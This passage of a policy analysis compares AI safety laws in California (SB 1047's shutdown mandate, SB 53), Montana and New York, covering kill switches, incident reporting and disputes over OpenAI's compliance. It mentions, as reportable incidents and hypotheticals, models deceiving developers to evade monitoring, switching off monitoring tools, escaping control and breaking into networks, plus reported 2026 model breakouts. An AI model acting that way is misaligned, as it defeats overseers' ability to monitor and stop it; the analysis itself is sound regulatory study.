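| Early June 2024 | All copies and derivatives on computers and storage devices that the developer or a cluster operator held or controlled | Exempt if users got the model under a standard licence that the developer did not negotiate or grant case by case |
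| June 20, 2024 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives that the developer controlled | Unclear, because the words about control applied only to derivatives |
| August 2024 (final) | Training, and any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled | Exempt |

The June change was meant to reassure open-source developers. The committee explained that companies could now build the shutdown capability into the hardware that ran a model, so downloaded models would not need a permanent kill switch. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, wrote on July 1 that the amendment made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's possession.

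Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, pointed out that the bill's new text applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it. Lawmakers corrected the wording in August.

The final exemption was unavoidable, but it excluded two of the situations where a shutdown would be most urgent, because a developer does not control a copy that someone has stolen or that has escaped to an outside server. The duty on computing clusters would rarely have helped, because it applied only to customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and running a stolen copy takes far less.

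### The arguments for and against

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and the bill's best-known critic, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024) that programmers would hesitate to build on open models if someone could switch them off, and that universities would suffer most because they depend on such models. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the shutdown duty did not apply once a model was out of the developer's control. At the time, the bill's text supported either reading, but the August amendment addressed Li's objection to the kill switch.

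The bill could still have discouraged companies from releasing open models. Brookings acknowledged that a jury might find it careless to publish the weights of a dangerous model without restrictions. But that risk came from the bill's duty of reasonable care, and companies may already face similar liability under ordinary negligence law.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, raised a different objection in a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She thought that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. But many companies already built products on such models, since a developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off even without a law.

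Andreessen Horowitz made a better version of this argument, that businesses could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General obtained a court order. This risk was real, but a court could order a shutdown only if the developer had broken the law.

The firm also argued that every developer would need a kill switch, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. This is unconvincing, because a company about to spend $100 million on computing power has a budget for it, and the bill let the developer estimate the cost using prices at the start of training.

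Its warning about attackers deserves more weight, because a control that can quickly stop every copy of a model would be an attractive target for a hacker or an angry employee. A developer could reduce the danger by requiring two people to approve a shutdown and by keeping the control off the public internet. The bill required protection against unauthorised access to the model but did not specifically mention the shutdown control.

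Other opponents objected to the whole approach. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) argued that the bill should have targeted misuse instead of regulating how companies develop models, and Andreessen Horowitz noted that creating bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. Criminal law can punish a person who misuses a model, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can stop a model that is causing damage without a person's instructions.

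Lofgren also warned that safety science was too immature for such a law, since standard tests for critical harm did not exist. This was a serious problem for the bill's testing requirements but mattered less for the shutdown capability, because a company can prepare to switch off a model without knowing exactly how dangerous it is. Deciding when to switch it off would still have been difficult without good tests.

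Google and Meta expressed concerns too, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, ThePrint reported.

Supporters mostly argued that the bill required little. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and stressed that developers would not need a licence or permission from the government. In September, employees of leading AI companies said it was "feasible and appropriate" for their employers to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, also backed the bill.

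Wiener's main argument was that the large developers had already promised to test their models for safety. Those promises are good evidence that the testing rules would have added little to what the companies already planned to spend, but they are less informative about the shutdown mandate. If developers could already turn off their own models, the mandate's benefit would have come mainly from requiring a capability that covered every copy, published conditions for using it, and an auditor to check both.

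Anthropic opposed the original terms but offered to support the bill if lawmakers amended it. After they adopted many of its suggestions, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on August 21 that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. In a letter that House Science Committee Democrats released on August 19, members of Congress thanked lawmakers for the changes but still found "substantial problems" with the bill.

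### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Newsom did not mention the shutdown mandate in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, without considering how people used them. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".

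Newsom was right that training compute is a rough measure of danger. The committee had conceded in its analysis that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, while one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The bill allowed the state to update the threshold for operations, but the $100 million minimum training cost was fixed, so cheaper models would have remained exempt. This problem is a reason to extend the law to more models rather than exempt the largest ones.

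The governor also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. The EU's rules for high-risk systems take the approach Newsom seemed to prefer. That approach works well for software with a known purpose, such as a hiring tool, but less well for a general-purpose model, which might summarise emails for one user and help another plan a cyberattack.

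The veto message called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. These positions are hard to reconcile for catastrophic risks, because the strongest evidence that a model can cause mass casualties would be an event in which it did. Tests and near misses can provide some evidence earlier, and the bill would have required developers to record their tests and report many near misses.

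Zvi, who supported the bill, argued in his line-by-line response *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes much of the text, but the shutdown provision was one of the few that prescribed what a developer had to be able to do.

Newsom proposed that researchers led by Li recommend new safeguards, Fortune (2024) reported. Wiener responded that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. California did not return to the idea of an emergency shutoff until a 2026 order.

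### Montana's smaller shutdown clause

Montana considered a narrower shutdown mandate a few months after the veto. The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), introduced in January 2025, was mainly meant to protect people's right to own and use computers. It limited state restrictions on computing to those "demonstrably necessary" for a compelling government interest. It also included a safety rule for AI that controls critical infrastructure.

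The rule applied to the organisation using the AI, such as a power company, not to the model's developer. This avoided most of the difficulties with SB 1047. A power company only has to disconnect the AI from the plant's controls and let its staff take over, which it can do even if the model's weights are public. It does not need to find every copy of the model or stop the model from running.

Montana lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement from the *Right to Compute Act* (2025) before the governor signed it on April 16, 2025.

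| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
| Shutdown | Be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Disruption | Consider the effects of a shutdown on critical infrastructure | No requirement |
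| Risk management policy | Required, with a fallback and a plan for operating without the AI | Required after the system is in use, with no fallback or operating plan specified |
| Review and testing | Review the policy every year and test it | No requirement |

The Act as passed requires the operator to write a "reasonable" policy and to consider a recognised standard when doing so, such as the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal rules is enough. The Act sets no deadline for writing the policy and no penalty for failing to write one, and the operator does not have to publish it or send it to the state.

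Even this duty may apply to few systems. An AI system is "critical" only if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. The Act also excludes many kinds of software, including cybersecurity tools and most chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

Some descriptions of the law are out of date. In January 2026, Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still listed it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". An amendment had removed that mandate, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes. The clause in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires only the policy, so a power company in Montana could comply with the Act without having any way to take back control from its AI.

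## California's SB 53, with published frameworks and a 15-day report, 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. It also requires every developer of a frontier model to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, but it does not require anyone to be able to shut a model down.

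### The California report and "trust but verify"

After the veto, Li led a working group on frontier AI with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They released a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on June 17.

The group took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the law should have them publish what they know, and others should be able to check it. The group cited tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer, and energy companies, which did not fully share what they knew about climate change.

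AI companies were also disclosing fairly little. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave 14 major developers an average score of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about how they reduced those risks.

The group thought disclosure alone would often not be enough. It also recommended third-party risk assessments, whistleblower protections, and incident reporting. Outside researchers would need legal protection, because companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research on their models. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and requires incident reports, but it neither protects outside researchers nor requires outside assessments.

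The group advised lawmakers to limit incident reporting at first to a tightly defined set of harms, so that agencies wouldn't receive too many trivial reports. Agencies would then study the reports and revise the criteria, and lawmakers could consider authorizing agencies to expand them.

SB 53 follows only the first half of this advice. Its definition of an incident is very narrow, and no agency can widen it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The legislature must vote on those changes too.

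### What changed between July and September 2025

The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, and the bill changed considerably in the Assembly. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July 16 hearing, describes the bill at that point and the amendments Wiener had agreed to make. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), covers the changes up to September 11. By then, the bill required incident reports to go to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

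| | Text of July 8 | With the July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General, and a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Cal OES, with a similar 24-hour rule |
| Harm that makes a risk catastrophic | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
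| Minimum annual revenue | None | $100 million | $500 million for the strictest duties, none for the rest |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Always reportable | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| New dangerous capability | Not reportable | Reportable when a model first reaches a threshold the company has set | Not reportable |
| Shutdown | No provision | Developer discloses whether it can shut down its own copies | No provision |
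| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Maximum penalty | Unspecified | $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that create a serious danger | $1 million per violation |

In July the committee had questioned whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond quickly to an imminent threat. An emergency agency is better placed to do that. The change also separated the office that receives reports from the one that seeks penalties, which might make companies more candid. But the separation is weak because Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies.

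The lower casualty threshold made the law cover more risks, but most later changes narrowed its scope. The July 8 text also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the enacted text counts only harm from a single incident. If a model acting on its own stole $100 million from each of 20 banks over a year, a developer could argue that these were 20 incidents and that none was catastrophic.

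Anthropic supported the bill and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. They thought a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also called the 15-day deadline inflexible because a company may not know all the facts by then. This last objection is weak because the first report can be very short and the company can amend it later.

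### Duties of large and smaller developers

A company is a frontier developer if it has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model, or has started training one and intends to use that many. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
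|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
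| Send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row contains an enforcement gap. Smaller developers must report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause in AGORA's copy of the statute names only large developers. Unless another law penalizes it, a smaller developer that hides an incident risks little.

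The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. The industry groups quoted this warning and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their point has some merit, since a start-up with billions of dollars in investment but little revenue would not need to publish a framework, however capable its models were.

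### The frontier AI framework

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
- reducing risks in light of those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
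- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
- protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

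The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. According to the committee, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could probably meet the disclosure requirement on outside assessors by writing that it uses none.

The incident-response requirement became much looser before enactment. The July version of the bill would have required developers to describe "in specific detail" how they would monitor for incidents, what steps they would take, and whom they would notify and when. The enacted law requires only a description of their general approach. Because "critical safety incident" is defined so narrowly, a response plan could comply without covering a theft of model weights in which nobody has been hurt.

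Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore weaken its commitments at any time, as long as it gives a reason. The law does not specify which version binds the developer between the change and its publication.

Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

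### Reports at release and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic report lists the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

A large developer also summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It may put this in a system card, which many developers already publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. For example, OpenAI's system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex has a safety section on training the model to avoid destroying data.

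These reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. A large developer also sends Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and communicates in writing. The committee considered this important because the most serious risks may emerge well before release. The July version would have made the assessments public, but under the enacted law only officials with a specific need to know can see the summaries, so outsiders cannot compare them with what the company says publicly.

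### False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules do not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

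The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report violations of the Act to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It also protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The July text covered contractors and advisers too, but lawmakers removed that protection, so an outside expert whom a developer hires to test a model has no protection under these rules.

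A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish or send a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making a prohibited statement. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog group that finds a violation has to persuade the state to act.

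### No shutdown duty

SB 53 does not require a developer to be able to stop a model, describe when it would do so, or test whether it can. Wiener had agreed in July to have developers disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies they owned and controlled, but the enacted law does not require even that. It also gives no official the power to order a shutdown.

If a company chose to promise a shutdown in its framework, SB 53 would bind it to that promise but would also let it remove the promise later and publish its reasons.

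### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Companies have to report four kinds of event, each with conditions that exclude many serious failures.

| Event | Conditions | Example that would probably not count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | A foreign government steals the weights but has not yet used them |
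| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results, presumably more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | A model acting on its own carries out a cyberattack that causes $300 million in damage |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results | An AI agent breaks into another company's network but hurts nobody |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It does so outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model lies during a test of whether it will lie |

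The law covers near misses only for deception, which can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. The exception for tests is fairly narrow. If a model deceived its developer during an ordinary coding test, the incident could still be reportable because the test was not designed to provoke deception.

The condition about increased risk is harder to apply. If a model switched off a monitoring tool and concealed this, engineers might disagree about whether it was a minor fault or a sign that the company could lose control of the model. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides that the risk has not materially increased, the state may never learn of the event.

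The AI model breakouts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in summer 2026 did not meet the conditions that trigger the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### The 15-day and 24-hour deadlines

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on March 1, someone dies in an attack using the stolen copy on June 1, and the developer learns of the connection on July 1. The theft does not count as a critical safety incident until the death on June 1, and the report is due on July 16, four and a half months after the theft.

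As in New York, a developer also has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The 24-hour rule has a flaw its drafters may not have intended, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require harm that has already happened. The committee's example of an emergency was a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon, but this does not seem to meet the definition of an incident if nobody has released the weapon. A responsible company would surely call the police anyway, though SB 53 might not require it to. The rule clearly works when people have already been hurt and others are still in danger.

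The report to Cal OES has the same four items as New York's form: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

The law allows a developer to amend its report if it learns more, but does not require it to do so. Nor does it require an analysis of the cause, a final report or a correction of the fault. Members of the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review every developer's report and may review those from the public. The Act does not empower Cal OES to demand logs or question staff, so the agency would have difficulty detecting an omission like the one in Cruise's crash reports.

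### Confidentiality, yearly summaries and federal rules

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law. Cal OES or the Attorney General may send incident and whistleblower reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity.

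From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must report yearly to the legislature and the governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. The first Cal OES report could be very short, because the law excludes most failures that hurt nobody. A low count would therefore be weak evidence of how often frontier models misbehave.

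Cal OES may also accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules. The federal reporting standards must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then complies with California's reporting section by meeting that standard.

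The federal standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state could receive less information if developers follow that standard instead of SB 53's incident-reporting rules. However, a developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also violate SB 53, so California could enforce federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary. The option covers only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish their frameworks under state law.

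### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Several companies had published safety policies before California required them. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. For these companies, the law mainly made such commitments enforceable.

The first public test came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI may not release a model rated "high" under the framework until it has put safeguards in place.

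The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. The group thought the framework also required protections against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Such a model might act deceptively, sabotage safety research or hide what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have had these protections in place before the release.

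OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required the extra protections only if a model had both high cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported the bill, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

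The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July 2026, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use of its models, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the state can enforce

Much depends on how a company words its framework, so a court would first have to decide what OpenAI had promised. If the court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in another reading might not excuse the missing safeguards, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. But that belief would be a strong defence against a claim that OpenAI had misled the public about its compliance.

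If the clarification in the safety report altered OpenAI's commitment, rather than just explaining what the framework already meant, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. Without this requirement, a company could narrow its promises in a system card whenever a new model failed to meet them.

Lawmakers dropped an audit requirement that would have helped identify unclear commitments. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its protocol and whether any part of it was too unclear to judge. Under the enacted law, nobody has the job of finding ambiguous commitments before a dispute arises. Companies also have a reason to write vaguely, since specific promises are easier to break.

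The July amendments would also have required a company to report when a model first reached one of the company's own thresholds for a dangerous capability. OpenAI would probably have had to report GPT-5.3-Codex's "high" cybersecurity rating whether or not it had adequate safeguards. The state would have received a warning without having to decide what the company's framework meant.

A later accusation concerns a more specific commitment, made in the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet SB 53's requirement. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would place the model in one of three tiers for each kind of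 risk, with different safeguards for each tier.

The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released between June and September. OpenAI instead rated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

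This case looks stronger than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because outsiders can check whether the tiers are there. If OpenAI did not assess the models as promised, it broke its framework. If it did, SB 53 required it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched particular regulations. That might explain why it used different labels for cybersecurity, but not why the assessment of loss of control is missing.

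If a court treated each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. A company the size of OpenAI could easily pay that, so the reputational damage of losing would probably matter more.

The state has also used other laws. In late September 2026, the Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office was also monitoring whether AI companies in general complied with California law.

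California sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state called the company a "public nuisance". A public-nuisance claim concerns harm or danger to the community, so the state can bring one without showing that a company broke a promise in its framework. SB 53 expressly leaves such duties under other laws in place.

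## New York and Illinois add shorter deadlines, a regulator and audits, 2025 to 2026

New York and Illinois have passed laws modeled on SB 53, but they require developers to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York also created an office that can write further rules, and Illinois requires a yearly independent audit. Developers don't have to report incidents in either state until January 1, 2027, so neither reporting system has a track record yet.

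### The RAISE Act as lawmakers passed it in June 2025

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act three months before California enacted SB 53. That version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) looked more like the vetoed SB 1047, though it had no shutdown mandate or audit requirement.

It applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. They would have had to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. They also could not have deployed a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Deployment included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban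 could have stopped a developer from using a dangerous model to write the company's software.

A developer would also have had to report any "safety incident" within 72 hours. A safety incident was either critical harm itself or one of four events, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" that the risk of critical harm had increased. The four events, which included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own, did not require anyone to be hurt. They were nearly the same as those in SB 1047, except that any unauthorised use of a model could count.

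New York governors can sign a bill on the understanding that lawmakers will change it the following year through a "chapter amendment." Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms on December 19, 2025, and signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one that mostly copies SB 53.

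### What the March 2026 version changed

The table compares the June 2025 bill with the final text from the New York State Legislature.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, or a smaller model trained from such a model for over $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the strictest duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
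| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Reportable event | Critical harm, or an event showing an increased risk of it | Critical safety incident, defined as in SB 53 |
| Start of the 72 hours | Learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
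| Recipient | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Duty to have appropriate safeguards | Yes | No, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

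The new definition of an incident probably matters more than the lower penalties. The June version would have required a report of stolen weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, but the final version, like SB 53, requires one only after someone dies or is injured.

The final text also drops the June version's rule on distillation, which means using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model could be almost as dangerous as the original, and the June version would have covered it if the computing power cost more than $5 million.

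Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report incidents and requiring them to report only those that had definitely happened, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got* (2025). Legislative leaders restored the 72-hour deadline and the requirement to report incidents that companies reasonably believe have happened.

Accounts of the December 2025 deal differed on what started the deadline. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that it ran from when a company determined that an incident had occurred, and did not mention reasonable belief. The final text includes both determination and reasonable belief as triggers.

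A section on employees' protections, rights and obligations was dropped even earlier. It was in the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, in March 2025, but was gone by June. Unlike SB 53, the final Act has no whistleblower protections. The Attorney General's office has partly made up for this with a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. The office publicised the portal in September 2026, but it does not stop employers from firing workers who use it.

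### When someone else modified the model

A developer may want to argue that the harm was somebody else's fault, for instance because a customer removed the model's safeguards. The June version built a test for this into its definition of critical harm. If another person inflicted the harm, it counted as the developer's only if all of these were true:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
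- the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities
- a different design, better security or better safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm

A developer could have used the test to conclude that it had no critical harm to report. It would then have had to report only if the event also showed an increased risk of future harm.

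The final version drops this test but keeps a general clause that lets a large developer assert that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. In *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Berman and Oberfield (2025) read the governor's terms as allowing companies to separate what they controlled from what third parties controlled. That should make companies somewhat more willing to report, because they can give their side at the same time.

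The clause gives a company a defence against blame but does not excuse it from reporting. If a customer removes a model's safeguards and then loses control of the model, and someone is injured, the developer should still file a report, and can add that the customer made the changes.

### Penalties and who faces them

New York requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the Attorney General can seek penalties only from large developers. California's law has the same gap.

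The June version also let the Attorney General seek a court order, such as one requiring a developer to adopt missing safeguards. The final Act's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The Attorney General may still be able to seek such orders under other laws, which the Act leaves in place.

The Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. SB 53 has no comparable exemption and does not expressly limit where it applies, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

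### New York's new AI office

In California, incident reports go to an existing emergency agency that cannot change the reporting rules. New York created a specialist office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three people officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. Companies renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

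The Act does not give the office the power to refuse or revoke a registration on safety grounds, as a licensing regulator usually could. After a hearing, a company that fails to file can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The Attorney General can separately seek up to $1 million for a missing document. The office also publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so a missing name would be easy to spot.

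Registered developers also pay for the office. The department divides the cost of administering the Act among them in "pro rata shares", but the Act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. The office's funding therefore does not depend on the legislature's yearly budget. However, so few companies are large enough to qualify that each will pay a noticeable part of the cost and has a reason to complain if the office grows.

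### The power to add reporting duties

The office's authority to write rules may be the most useful difference from California. The Act lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements and gives three examples: providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

The first example could fix a weakness in the law. The initial report needs only four short items, and the developer may amend it but doesn't have to. Without a new law, the office could require a second report with the cause, the affected systems and the repairs, much as the EU's Code of Practice does.

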